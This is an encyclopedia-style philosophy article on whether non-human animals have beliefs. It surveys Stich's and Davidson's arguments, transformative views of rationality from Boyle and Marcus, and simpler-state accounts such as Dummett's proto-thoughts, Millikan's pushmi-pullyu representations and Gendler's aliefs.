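Stephen Stich, in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), accepted much of Davidson's holism but drew a different conclusion. A dog digs in the yard, and its owner says that it believes there is a bone there. The owner knows that bones are parts of skeletons, that animals grow them and that they can break and heal. The dog presumably knows none of this. So the word "bone" credits the dog with a way of thinking that it does not have. The owner might try "hard thing that is good to chew", but "hard" and "thing" also have their places in a human web of beliefs, and the difficulty returns. His reasoning comes to this:

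1. A sentence of ours states what a creature believes only if we share enough background beliefs with it.
2. We do not share enough background beliefs with dogs.
3. Therefore no sentence of ours states what a dog believes.

Davidson thought the background beliefs had to be true, whereas Stich thought they had to agree with ours. Stich noted that a subject with no false beliefs could still share too few of ours for us to say what it thinks. Unlike Davidson, he also allowed that a creature might have far fewer beliefs than we do and still have some. Starzak and Newen read Stich as holding that a dog may well believe something, but that we can never say what it believes.

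Being unable to say what animals believe would be a problem for comparative psychology even if they have beliefs. Saying that a dog dug by the fence "because it has a belief" explains nothing unless we also say what the dog believes.

This problem may be partly one of principle and partly a result of not having run the right tests. Suppose the dog has been digging by the fence and we want to know whether it is thinking of a bone. The table lists distinctions the dog might have to draw, with a test for each where one exists.

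| What the dog would have to distinguish | Can behaviour test it? |
|---|---|
| A bone from a stick of the same size | Yes. Give both the same meaty smell and see which one the dog keeps. |
| A real bone from a plastic one that smells and feels similar | Yes. If the dog never treats them differently, it is thinking of something broader than bones. |
| A bone from other food | Yes. Swap the hidden bone for a biscuit and see whether the dog goes on searching after it finds the biscuit. |
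| A bone that is still there from one that has gone | Yes. Let the dog watch someone remove the bone, then see whether it still digs. |
| A part of an animal from a hard object that merely resembles one | In part. A dog might learn to look for bones in carcasses, but this could show only that it knows where bones turn up. |
| Something that once held an animal upright from something that never did | No obvious test. |

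A dog that passed the first four tests would have much in common with its owner where bones are concerned. If it passed three but failed the one with the plastic bone, the owner should describe its thoughts using a phrase like "one of those meaty things to chew" instead of "bone". This is close to a proposal that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Armstrong, José Luis Bermúdez and others, which is to study what an animal can tell apart and then stipulate that the words in the ascription mean no more than those discriminations support. Dogs could not pass the test in the last row, so if thinking of bones requires passing it, dogs do not think of bones, but many small children would fail it as well.

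Dogs can make fine distinctions among objects. One dog that Starzak and Newen mention knew 200 objects and could fetch whichever one its owner named. Learning names falls far short of language in Davidson's sense, which involves expressing thoughts and understanding other speakers, but it shows that a dog can tell individual things apart by more than a general smell of food.

### Approximate content

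Starzak and Newen think Davidson and Stich both ask for more precision than anyone needs. *De re* reports often explain behaviour well enough. In an example they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a small boy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother explains that he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Her report explains the tears even though the boy does not know his teacher's name.

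In another of Starzak and Newen's examples, which is closer to the dog's case, a three-year-old believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow and starts painting him a picture. She could not define "uncle" and has never thought about siblings of parents. Her belief still explains the painting, and nobody who hears the explanation supposes that she has an adult's understanding of families. Starzak and Newen say that we interpret such belief reports in light of what we know about three-year-olds, and that we can interpret reports about an animal in light of what we know about its species.

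Stich can answer part of this because, as Starzak and Newen concede, he requires webs of belief to be only sufficiently similar, not identical. He can therefore accept that the child's beliefs are close enough to ours and deny that the dog's are. Starzak and Newen reply that he assumes we know how much similarity is enough, when in practice it depends on what we are trying to explain. "It thinks there is a bone by the fence" is good enough to predict where the dog will dig, but we need a better description to predict whether a plastic bone will fool it.

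Starzak and Newen's main example involves rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats learn that if they find ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, they will find chocolate in the seventh arm at midday. Starzak and Newen describe the rats as believing this conditional. They argue that the rats' state has separate components for the kind of food, the place and the time, because the rats can quickly learn new combinations of these.

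Wittgenstein said that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it *tomorrow*, and a set of university notes, *Donald Davidson*, presents *Rational Animals* as a defence of that thought. The rats bear on this remark because they seem to connect what happens at one time of day with what happens at another. But a rat that goes to the seventh arm at midday may only be remembering what it ate that morning. To show that it expects chocolate later, one would need some sign of the expectation in the morning. The rat's behaviour may therefore not support attributing to it the thought "I will find chocolate at midday", although it still supports the looser claim that the rat remembers which food was where.

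Indeterminate content need not amount to no content. A rough map may not settle whether the pond is forty or fifty metres from the gate, but it can still put the pond on the wrong side of the road. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the dog takes the thing by the fence to be a *bone* or a *chewy thing*, but the dog can still be wrong about where it is. Starzak and Newen quote the philosopher Jacob Beck, who argues that humans, too, cannot find exact words for some of their own basic representations, and that trying to put these into words distorts them.

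Roskies raises a simpler objection to the demand for precision. Davidson observed that propositional attitudes and sentences both have definite content. This would show that attitudes need sentences only if nothing except language could have definite content, and Davidson never showed that. Roskies also doubts that all human beliefs have definite content.

Glock's position lies between lingualism and the view that animal thought differs from ours only in degree. Couto (2022) quotes him as calling Davidson the leading contemporary lingualist, but also as finding that Davidson's reflections point towards "a modified intermediate position", on which animals have thoughts of a different kind from those of adult humans. Glock also rejects the term "propositional attitude" as misguided, and Starzak and Newen count him among those who credit animals with beliefs that are not propositional. If he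 is right that such beliefs are not relations to propositions, they need not match an exact sentence, and Stich's failure to find one for the dog's belief is much less damaging.

### Davidson's argument from the concept of belief

Davidson put more trust in a second argument, which does not depend on how precisely anyone can describe the dog's belief:

1. A creature has propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
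2. It has beliefs only if it can be surprised to find that things are not as it believed.
3. It can be surprised in this way only if it has the concept of belief, and so grasps that what it believed was false.
4. It has the concept of belief only if it grasps objective truth, the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be.
5. It grasps objective truth only if it has language.
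6. Therefore a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

The third premise resembles Aquinas's view that animals can replace a judgment but cannot find it false. Aquinas concluded that animals judge in a lesser way, while Davidson concluded that they have no beliefs.

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher of psychology, has described how a creature might be surprised without thinking "I was wrong." Someone reaches into a pocket for a coin and finds the pocket empty. On his account, a mechanism compares two contents, *there is a coin in the pocket* and *there is no coin in the pocket*, and triggers a reaction when they conflict. The eyes widen, chemicals that raise alertness enter the blood, and attention turns to the pocket. For Carruthers, being surprised consists in feeling these changes. The mechanism can detect the conflict and trigger the reaction without the information that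 the person *believed* one of the contents.

The psychologist Karen Wynn found what looks like this kind of surprise in five-month-old infants. She put a toy behind a screen while the infant watched, and then added a second. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Experimenters have obtained similar results with monkeys and apes, which never learn to speak. Roskies concludes that surprise does not require language. In her view, an infant that compares what it expected with what it sees, and accepts what it sees, already has a minimal grasp of the difference between belief and reality.

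Her reading conflicts with Carruthers's. On Carruthers's, surprise needs no concept of belief, so longer looking cannot show that infants have one. On hers, infants have a thin version of the concept before they have language. Davidson's argument fails on either reading, at the third premise on Carruthers's and at the fifth on hers. Longer looking is modest evidence for either, since an infant may look longer at something simply because it is less familiar.

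Davidson could insist that he meant a richer kind of surprise, which involves thinking that one's earlier belief was false. Looking times do not show that infants have this kind of surprise. But then the second premise needs defending. When a two-year-old says that she thinks the ball is under the bed, few people would deny that she believes it, yet many psychologists hold that children do not understand false belief until about four. Roskies argues that Davidson's reasoning seems sound only because "concept of belief" can have a thin sense when he claims that every believer has it and a rich sense when he claims that it requires language. According to Couto, Davidson dropped surprise in his later papers and relied directly on the concept of belief. This avoids the objections to surprise, but he still has to choose between a thin concept and a rich one.

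Davidson also denied that an animal shows it has beliefs by improving with correction. Young vervet monkeys often give alarm calls for the wrong things, and on one interpretation the adults' responses correct them. Davidson thought that such correction changes what a creature is disposed to do without teaching it that anything was *incorrect*. He compared toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. The comparison fits some kinds of training, in which a new habit replaces an old one, but whether it fits everything animals do after a mistake depends on experiments that Davidson did not discuss.

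### The step to language

Davidson used the idea of triangulation to argue that the grasp of objective truth he required of believers takes language. In triangulation, two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. When a child learning the word "cat" says it, her utterance has many causes, including the animal, the light reflected from it and the state of her eyes. Her teacher has no access to the state of her eyes but does respond to the animal. Davidson held that the child's word is about the animal because that is the cause she and her teacher share. By comparing her view with someone else's, she can also learn that things are a certain way and that either of them might be wrong about it.

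Roskies objects that two creatures can attend to the same object and respond to each other without speaking, as in any joint activity. Roskies also objects that the child must take her teacher to be part of the world outside her before she can learn anything from the comparison, so she cannot first get the idea of such a world from it.

It is also uncertain how much a creature would learn merely by keeping track of different views. The essay *awareness of belief* gives the example of Tom, who thinks it is not raining and knows that Molly thinks it is. Davidson thought Tom must be able to understand that one of them is wrong. If Davidson was mistaken, a creature could be aware of conflicting beliefs without having the idea of a false belief, and comparing views would not be enough to give it a grasp of truth.

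Davidson thought that triangulation requires speech because it involves ascribing beliefs to others, and he had argued that nobody can properly ascribe beliefs to a creature that does not talk. Robert Lurz, who works on animal minds, replied that those arguments show at most that these ascriptions are *unjustified*. People ascribe beliefs to their dogs every day, so such ascriptions are plainly possible. An animal might likewise ascribe beliefs to other animals without justification, and triangulation requires only that it make the ascriptions.

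Davidson claimed that only communication could give a creature the contrast between belief and truth, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this". He added that he had no idea how else a creature could acquire that contrast.

Couto uses such admissions to argue that Davidson was never a lingualist and held only that nobody could confirm that a speechless creature has beliefs. In one passage about monkeys that cry out at danger, he does say that he is not arguing that they lack beliefs. This reading makes his conclusion more modest, but Couto acknowledges a problem with it. Davidson thought that all interpretation, including that of speech, is somewhat indeterminate. If indeterminacy is the reason for doubting that dogs have beliefs, it is also a reason for doubting that other people have them, which he did not want to say. Couto replies that only speech lets an interpreter judge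 a creature by standards of reason, but she concedes that this may not solve the problem.

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson drew a more cautious conclusion from holism, that "there probably can't be much thought without language". This is consistent with a dog thinking that the cat is up the oak while having few other thoughts about cats or trees.

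## The view that reason makes human belief a different kind of state

Davidson doubted that a creature without language could have beliefs. Some later philosophers, who also think that reason sets humans apart, allow that animals have beliefs but hold that a human belief is a different kind of state. In *‘Belief’ and Belief*, Marcus gives the example of a dog who goes to the door because he believes Jones is home from work, and a person who goes to the door because he believes the same thing. The dispute is over whether "believes" refers to the same state in both cases.

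On an additive view, a person perceives, wants and believes much as a dog does, but can also reason, which lets him ask, for example, whether the car he took to be Jones's really was. Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, describes such theories as starting with an account of perception and desire that doesn't mention reflecting on reasons. They then add reflection as an independent capacity to "monitor" and "regulate" the beliefs and actions that perception and desire produce.

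Boyle instead defends a transformative view, on which reason changes what perceiving, wanting and believing are. In *Essentially Rational Animals*, Boyle concludes that rationality transforms all our principal mental powers and so makes our minds different in kind from those of other animals. The idea has medieval precedents. *The Intellectual Animal*, a discussion of Boyle's work, opens with a passage in which Aquinas says that the sensitive part of the soul is nobler in humans than in animals because it is united with a nobler form.

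Much of the recent interest in this view comes from John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994). McDowell argued that when a person sees a cup on the table, her seeing it already involves concepts, so what she sees can be her reason for believing that the cup is there. Animals are also sensitive to their surroundings, but in his view people have this sensitivity in a special form.

### Two problems for the additive view

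Boyle argues that additive theories face two difficulties like those that troubled Descartes's division between mind and body. One, which he calls the Interaction Problem, is that if perception and desire are what they are independently of reason, it is hard to see how reason could act on them in the right way. A person who concludes that Jones is away does not usually need a further step to drop the belief that he is home, because she has already changed her mind in reaching the conclusion.

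The Unity Problem is that if a person's reason oversees an animal that perceives and wants things, it is unclear why she should think of that animal as "I" rather than "it". Overseeing an animal does not require being that animal, as when a zookeeper watches a bear and keeps it out of trouble.

An additive theorist could reply that the overseer and the animal are the same creature using different abilities. Someone who checks her own spelling uses one ability to spell and another to check, but she is one person doing both. This is a fair answer to the Unity Problem but a weaker one to the Interaction Problem. After spotting a misspelling, she must still correct it, whereas someone who concludes that a belief is false normally gives it up without a further step.

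### Grice's rule and the word "belief"

The transformative view seems to conflict with ordinary speech, in which people use the word "believes" for dogs and humans alike. The philosopher Paul Grice wrote that "senses are not to be multiplied beyond necessity". In Marcus's example, "I love you" sometimes means "please turn out the light", but we shouldn't count this as a second sense of the phrase, because the listener works it out from the situation. By Grice's rule, we should look for this kind of explanation before deciding that a word has more than one meaning.

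Marcus replies that everyone can accept the rule, but that it is almost impossible to enforce without assuming an answer to the disputed question. He also thinks that words with several related senses are very common. Aristotle noted that people call both an animal and its food healthy, though food is healthy because of what it does for the animal. Marcus quotes the linguist Robyn Carston, who says that a meaning listeners at first had to infer can become one of a word's established senses. If such words are very common, it would be unsurprising for "belief" to be one of them.

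That still leaves Marcus to show that it does. He begins with two senses in which people apply the word to other people:

- **Knowledge-minus belief.** Someone believes that *p* in this sense if and only if, for all she knows, she knows that *p*. Marcus takes this analysis from Timothy Williamson. To the believer, the state is just like knowledge, but the speaker who calls it a belief leaves open whether it is knowledge or implies that it is not.
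- **Weak belief.** Someone believes that *p* in this sense if she relies on *p* in thought and action despite believing that she does not know it. "I believe he's run out of bullets" can express a belief of this kind.

Marcus illustrates the difference with an imagined trial. Jana has shot someone and tells the prosecutor that she believed the gun was empty. The prosecutor asks why, if she merely believed it, she did not check. Jana answers that she had no doubt, because she thought she had just examined the gun, though she had examined a different one. The prosecutor had taken her to mean weak belief, but she meant belief without doubt.

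A follower of Grice could say that the prosecutor understood the word and only drew the wrong inference about how sure Jana had been. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that belief is always weak, in the sense that it takes very little evidence. They pointed out that "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds fine, while "It's raining but I'm not sure it's raining" does not. Marcus replies that weak evidence cannot explain what weak belief explains unless the believer is aware that the evidence is weak. Suppose Tweedledum stays back from a cliff because he is not sure the fence will hold. Tweedledee has no such doubt and stays back only because of a fear of falling that he knows is irrational. The difference is that Tweedledum recognises how weak his evidence is.

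### From human doubt to animal belief

Marcus uses weak belief to argue that the states people call beliefs in humans and in animals are different:

1. To believe something weakly, a creature must be aware that it falls short of knowing it.
2. This awareness takes the concept of knowledge and the ability to examine one's own beliefs, which language makes possible.
3. A creature without reason therefore has no weak beliefs.
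4. Weak belief is a weakened form of unhedged belief. "It's true, but it might not be" adds a doubt to "it's true", so if a person can put the doubtful belief into words, she can put the undoubted one into words as well.
5. A human's unhedged beliefs therefore also exercise the abilities that reason brings, even when they are not on her mind.
6. Animals have unhedged beliefs without any of these abilities, so "belief" stands for a different state in their case.

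Marcus considers a dog, Fido, that seems to be a counterexample to the third step. Fido's owner says that Fido believes his bone is in the neighbour's yard but isn't sure, and that he would brave the neighbour's Rottweiler if he were more confident. Marcus denies that this is weak belief, because in a dog we cannot separate reluctance caused by doubt from reluctance caused by fear. But we could try to separate them by removing the Rottweiler and making the bone's scent fainter. If Fido then searched only half-heartedly, fear would not be the reason. Marcus could still say that Fido was less confident without being aware that his evidence was weak, and a half-hearted search would not disprove that.

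The argument depends mostly on its fourth and fifth steps. Marcus compares weak belief to a wheelie, because anyone who does a wheelie also exercises the ability to ride a bicycle on two wheels. But the comparison can also be used against him, since many children who cannot do a wheelie ride to school in just the same way as children who can. Similarly, the dog and the person might have the same kind of belief that Jones is home, although only the person can go on to doubt it. Marcus needs to show that the ability to doubt changes the belief itself, and it is not clear that the argument from weak belief does so.

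Marcus also argues more directly that reason makes human belief a different kind of state. Most philosophers agree that a false belief is defective, whether a person or an animal holds it, and that a believer who does not act as if the belief were true also falls short. A person understands these standards. She takes herself to be committed to whatever follows from her belief and to rejecting whatever is incompatible with it, and her own assessment can settle what she believes. A dog's belief can meet or fail the same standards, but the dog does not understand them. Marcus therefore describes the standards as internal to human beliefs and external to animal ones.

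Marcus acknowledges that this might only be a difference in the surroundings of a single kind of state. He compares it to the difference between a rat's tail and a doll's. A doll with a rat's tail glued to it would not have a tail in the sense that a rat does, because a tail in that sense is a working part of a living animal. He argues that however closely a dog's brain processes resembled a person's, the resemblance alone could not show that they had the same kind of belief. The example shows that what a thing is can depend on its place in a larger whole. But some things stay the same when their surroundings change, as a coin does when it moves from a purse to a till, and the example does not establish whether a belief is like the tail or the coin.

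### What the view allows animals

Marcus still accepts that animals learn about the world by perceiving it, think, and act on what they have learned. He also accepts that their beliefs can be false, and he is sympathetic to Ernest Sosa's notion of animal knowledge, which is less demanding than human knowledge. On Marcus's view, the gazelle at the waterhole responds sensibly to the rustle but cannot hold something true for a reason, because it does not take the rustle to support its belief.

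Marcus also says that his theory does not specify which creatures are rational. If chimpanzees turned out to examine their beliefs in the required way, he would classify their beliefs with ours and keep the distinction.

It is harder to say what human and animal beliefs still have in common. The talk *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argued that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which humans do, they do not perceive at all. Marcus offers a reply in the case of belief, suggesting that human and animal belief may be two species of one genus. Red and blue are both colours, though neither consists of a neutral colour with redness or blueness added. Similarly, human and animal beliefs could both really be beliefs without sharing a core to which humans add something.

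### Infants and beliefs formed without reflection

Marcus's account of human belief is meant for adults with unimpaired minds, so a baby's beliefs would seem to be of the animal kind. McDowell accepted something like this, since he thought human infants are merely animals with a special potential, who acquire reason through an ordinary upbringing, above all by learning to speak. There need be no exact moment when a child becomes rational, just as there is none when a tadpole becomes a frog.

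A belief that lasts through the change is more of a problem for the transformative view. Suppose a girl learns at two that the biscuits are in the blue tin. At eight she still believes it, but now she can say how she knows and would reconsider if her brother said he had moved them. On the transformative view, her belief has become a different kind of state, though she has learned nothing new about the biscuits. An additive theorist would say that the belief has stayed the same and she has gained new abilities to question it. This description is simpler, and a defender of the transformative view needs a further reason to reject it, such as Boyle's two problems.

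Adults also form most of their beliefs without reflection. A man may believe his phone is on the dining table because he remembers leaving it there. When he sees that the table is bare, he stops believing this without reviewing any evidence, and his change of mind seems much like the gazelle's. Defenders of the transformative view reply that a rational belief need not come from reflection, as long as the believer *can* reflect on it. In a passage that Melis and Monsó quote, Boyle says that rational activities have "a certain intelligibility from the subject's own perspective". If asked why he thinks the phone isn't there, the man could answer at once that he has just looked at the table.

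The reply works less well where people cannot give their reasons. *Detachment, Involvement, and Rationality* (2007) disagrees with McDowell about whether people can always step back from what they are doing and give reasons for it. An employer with an unconscious bias may mark down certain applicants and sincerely deny thinking less of them. Marcus holds that human belief includes the ability to avow it, so he would have to say the bias is not a human belief in his sense. But the bias still guides what the employer does, which suggests that reason has not transformed every state in an adult mind that functions as a belief.

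Boyle has since revised his account of reflection. Roessler explains in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* that Boyle's book *Transparency and Reflection* distinguishes reflection from a more basic, "non-positional" self-awareness. For example, a man absorbed in counting coins can immediately say that he is counting, though he was attending to the coins and not to himself. Boyle now holds that only the basic kind is essential to a human mind and that reflection is a further accomplishment. This makes it easier to see how an unreflective human belief could differ from a gazelle's. But Roessler calls this claim a "striking 'additive' element" and questions how well it fits with the rest of Boyle's view.

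### Reflective and unreflective responsiveness to reasons

Melis and Monsó think that philosophers and comparative psychologists often disagree about animal rationality because they mean different things by it. Researchers who call starlings rational may mean only that the birds' behaviour is effective, a standard that an addict who maximises his intake of a drug also meets. Others mean that the behaviour helps a creature survive and reproduce, which makes even plants rational. Philosophers who deny that animals are rational are asking whether an animal can form and revise its beliefs in response to reasons, and they do not dispute that animal behaviour is effective or that it helps animals survive and reproduce.

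The gazelle does this without thinking about its evidence as evidence. Melis and Monsó contrast this with reflective responsiveness, in which a creature identifies something *as* evidence and assesses it in thought. They take these two conditions from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. In their example, Bill hears on the radio that employers have accepted the workers' demands, and so believes that a rail strike will be called off. If asked why, he can cite the report, and he understands why it bears on the strike and the weather forecast does not.

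Bill's answer has the form "I believe this because of that", which is a thought about his own thoughts. Many philosophers hold that such thoughts, and therefore reflection, require language. Melis and Monsó reply that a creature can assess evidence without thinking about its own beliefs. They appeal to undermining defeaters, which remove the support for a belief without supporting a rival one. Suppose a walker learns that someone has been turning the signposts round. She now has a reason to distrust the next signpost, but no reason to think that the village is to the left rather than the right. She has to think that the sign is unreliable, which is a thought about the sign and not about her own mind.

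If an animal can have a thought of that kind, it meets both of Korsgaard's conditions without language. Melis and Monsó think some experiments, including several with chimpanzees, suggest that animals can have such thoughts. When they wrote, however, they knew of no published study designed to test this.

Even a clear positive result would not refute the transformative view, because Marcus could count the animals that passed the test as rational. But he would then have to stop tying rational belief to the ability to put a belief into words and avow it, since a chimpanzee that distrusted a misleading source would be assessing evidence without being able to do either. He could instead insist that assessing evidence falls short of grasping what follows from a belief and what is incompatible with it. He would then need to explain why assessing evidence is not already a way of holding something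 true for a reason.

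## The view that animals have simpler states than belief

Boyle and Marcus accept the word "belief" for animals but deny that it refers to the same state as in humans. Other philosophers, who think that a dog does more than react to stimuli but that calling its state a belief overstates it, have tried to describe that state directly. Medieval writers explained it by the estimative power. Modern philosophers have proposed several accounts and disagree about what the animal is missing.

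### Dummett's proto-thoughts

The logician Gottlob Frege remarked that a dog can tell being attacked by one dog from being attacked by several. Michael Dummett discusses this remark in *Orígenes de la filosofía analítica*, the Spanish edition of his book on the origins of analytic philosophy. He imagines a dog that stands firm on a path against a single hostile dog, retreats from more than one, and seems to look round to make sure there is only one. Frege resisted saying that such a dog thinks "there is only one dog there", because it has no inkling of what being bitten by one bigger dog has in common with chasing one cat, and so has no concept of *one*. Dummett concludes that the dog has a proto-thought, which no sentence expresses exactly because any sentence would bring in concepts that the dog lacks.

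Stich had the same trouble with the dog and its bone, but Dummett also says what a proto-thought consists of. He starts with human drivers and rowers, who have to judge the speed and course of approaching traffic and work out how to avoid it. This takes intense concentration, but they do not do it in words. According to Dummett, they imagine movements superimposed on the scene they see. Such thinking is spatial, and it also covers how things would move and what would happen if they collided, so it takes in whether an object is rigid or flexible, solid or liquid. Dummett is reluctant to call proto-thoughts true or false, but he insists that they can be mistaken, as when a driver misjudges a gap.

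Dummett suggests that animals' thinking consists of images laid over the scene in front of them. They can solve quite difficult problems this way. He mentions the chimpanzees that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied, and a pony that came to a cattle grid, lay down and rolled across it. But he thinks that, because animals think in such images, they cannot have a thought unconnected with what they are doing at the time. A person on her way to work, by contrast, may suddenly realise that she has left a document at home, and turn back for it.

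Proto-thoughts contain proto-concepts. A cat seems to have expectations about a dog's behaviour, and even its teeth, that are as definite as any person's, so Dummett allows that the cat recognises the dog as a dog. But he holds that it lacks the concept of a dog, because it cannot think that all dogs are hairy, wonder whether there are exceptions, or reflect that some dogs are hairier than others.

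The connection with present activity is hard to make precise. A jay that flies back to a buried nut is doing something now, but the nut is out of sight. If flying towards the nut connects the jay's thought with its present activity, then turning the car round connects the driver's thought about her document with hers. If it does not, the jay is doing something that Dummett says no animal can do. His claim is clearest for information that the animal has no use for at the time.

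### Bermúdez's proto-logic

Dummett says little about which inferences a pony could make. José Luis Bermúdez takes up this problem in his book *Thinking Without Words*. Butterfill (2004), reviewing the book, lists some of the evidence for thought without language, from toolmaking to infants' reactions to apparently impossible events. Bermúdez tries to explain what kind of thinking this is.

Much ordinary reasoning depends on the word "not". Logical negation turns any complete thought into another that is true exactly when the first is false. Bermúdez holds that creatures without language cannot negate thoughts in this way. He suggests that they use pairs of contraries instead, such as *present* and *absent*. Because contraries exclude each other, a creature that takes a thing to be present is ready to reject its absence. It can rely on its grasp of what causes what in place of "if … then".

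Suppose a monkey has learned that birds fall silent when a leopard is near. It could then reason as follows:

1. When a leopard is present, birdsong is absent.
2. Birdsong is present.
3. So the leopard is absent.

The monkey has reached a conclusion that a person would reach with "not", but none of its thoughts contains a negation. Bermúdez (2006) claims in *Animal reasoning and proto-logic* that animals could reason in ways like this without logical concepts and without using the internal structure of their thoughts. On this view, the monkey can treat *leopard present* as a single unit and need not break it down into a leopard and its being there.

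This lets the monkey do less than negation would. A person can deny the first step and think that silent birds have nothing to do with leopards. A monkey with only *present* and *absent* might stop relying on the connection between them, but it could not think that there is no connection.

Morales, in *Animal Reasoning*, objects that Bermúdez has reintroduced logical negation, since representing something as absent would serve the same function. He also cites experiments on false belief, pretence and communication in which at least some primates had difficulty representing absent things. He proposes an alternative based on expectation and non-symbolic judgments of similarity. A monkey that expects a leopard and finds a scene unlike the one it expected could change its behaviour without representing the leopard's absence. This account could also explain how the monkey responds to birdsong,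 if mornings with birdsong have been safe before. It would have more difficulty explaining a monkey that drew the right conclusion from two facts it had never encountered together.

Aguilera (2010), in *Animales sin lenguaje en el espacio de los conceptos*, thinks Bermúdez underestimates animal thought. Bermúdez calls it nonconceptual because he believes that conceptual thought has to take place in language. Aguilera replies that several kinds of animal behaviour involve representing and inferring in ways that meet the usual requirements for having concepts. One common requirement is that a creature that can think that the leopard is near and that the snake is asleep can also think that the snake is near. If an animal can recombine its thoughts like this, its lack of language is a poor reason to deny that it has concepts.

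### Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations

Bermúdez's monkey still has to combine its conclusion with a desire before it can act. Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) describes a simpler state that needs no such step. It begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a grocery list that can be either instructions for what to buy or a record of what was bought. If the list and the shopping bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is instructions and in the list when it is a record. Desires are like the instructions, and beliefs are like the record. Millikan argues that some representations are like both at once, and names them after the pushmi-pullyu in the Doctor Dolittle stories, an animal with a head at each end.

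Millikan's main example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call both describes the situation, that there is food here now, and directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan assumes that the chick does not form a belief that there is food, consult its desire to eat and then work out what to do. The call leads the chick directly to approach, and where it goes depends on where the food is.

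Millikan explains how such a call can be wrong by appealing to its function. A thing's function is, roughly, whatever it has done that explains why it keeps being reproduced. Hens keep making the call because it has led chicks to food, which it can do only when there is food, so a call made where there is none misrepresents the situation. A thing can even fail to perform its function more often than it succeeds. The blink reflex goes off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, but keeping things out is still its function.

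Millikan thinks that birdsong, alarm calls and honeybee dances are probably of this kind, and that perception may be too, because seeing a gap is partly seeing a way through it. She considers these states more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a pure description or a pure goal only by combining the two, which requires some practical inference. It must also be able to store facts for which it has no immediate use. She expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, as specialised forms of states that both described the world and directed action.

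The bees are a less clear example than the hen. Millikan mentions evidence that a bee has a map of its surroundings and that another bee's dance leads it to mark the nectar on the map. She still counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation because she assumes a bee uses it only to fly to the nectar. But she adds in a note that a bee will ignore a dance that indicates nectar where it has already found a large body of water. The bee seems to be checking the dance against what it already knows, which is a modest form of combining information. The hen's chick, as Millikan describes it, does nothing like this.

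The theory behind the proposal, which Millikan shares with other philosophers, explains what a state represents by its biological function. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if these philosophers also say that simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, it follows that all representations are, including ordinary beliefs. The label would then no longer distinguish the hen's call from a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard. One can avoid this result by distinguishing the states by what the animal can do with them, whatever gives them their content.

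Ward (2026) sets a stricter condition for saying that a state directs an animal towards an outcome. The state must help bring about the outcome in a way that does not depend on any particular behaviour. A chick that can only run towards the sound would probably fail this condition, while one that also went round a fence or waited for a gap would more plausibly meet it. Ward concludes that we should attribute such states much more sparingly.

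Some representations may also be more complex than the hen's call but simpler than beliefs. Danón describes pushmi-pullyu states of this kind and suggests that an animal could attribute them to others. The animal could then predict others' behaviour more flexibly than if it attributed only the simplest pushmi-pullyu states, without needing to understand beliefs.

### Gendler's aliefs

Tamar Gendler describes a similar state in adult humans. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) uses the example of a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the floor. People who step onto it believe it will hold, or they would stay off. Yet one visitor clung to the side and to a guard's arm and did not dare move to the middle. Gendler says such people believe they are safe but *alieve* that they are in danger. An alief is a representation, a feeling and a readiness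 to act, linked by association. On the walkway, these are the appearance of a cliff, fear and an impulse to retreat.

Gendler also draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. His team gave participants a piece of fudge, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a muffin and the other like dog faeces. Participants were very reluctant to eat the one shaped like faeces, although they knew the ingredients were identical. In another experiment, participants threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked than at neutral faces.

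Gendler considers whether these people might be uncertain, deceiving themselves or forgetting what they know. Her best evidence against forgetting is her own behavior after she flew to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she needed the money because she did not have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

Gendler calls aliefs "associative, automatic, and arational", and says that humans share them with other animals. Like Millikan's representations, they can lead to action without a separate desire, because the state itself includes the push to act. Miyazono connects the two proposals in *Aliefs and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, though he notes that Gendler's claims are controversial. In Gendler's account, aliefs also include feeling, so the concept naturally fits a dog that cringes at a raised stick. The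 visitor on the walkway can tell herself that the glass is solid, but a dog that had only aliefs would have no belief to counter its cringing.

Some critics see no need for a new kind of state that binds seeing, fear and impulse together. The visitor sees a drop, feels afraid and believes that the glass will hold, and these familiar states may be enough to explain her behaviour. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) offers another alternative, using the example of someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel thinks that this person judges one thing in the moment, while their longer-term belief is "in-between", neither clearly present nor clearly absent. Gendler denies that her own cases are like this, because the visitor clearly believes that the walkway is safe.

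Such a conflict is harder to show in an animal, because nobody can ask a dog what it believes. But Gendler also identifies a person's belief by how they would bet and how they behave overall, and researchers can observe a dog's overall behaviour. Suppose a dog trembles on a glass floor but crosses it every day to reach its bowl. It behaves on the whole as if the floor will hold, and the trembling conflicts with this. The dog would seem to have both an alief and something more like a belief that conflicts with it. So good evidence that animals have aliefs might also be evidence that they have states more like beliefs.

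### Hurley's islands of practical rationality

Susan Hurley focuses more on how widely an animal can use a state than on what the state is made of. She holds that an animal's reasons are its own, rather than habits that happen to work, only if they form a connected whole and the animal can make mistakes. She denies that the animal also needs "inferential promiscuity", the ability to combine any piece of information with any other.

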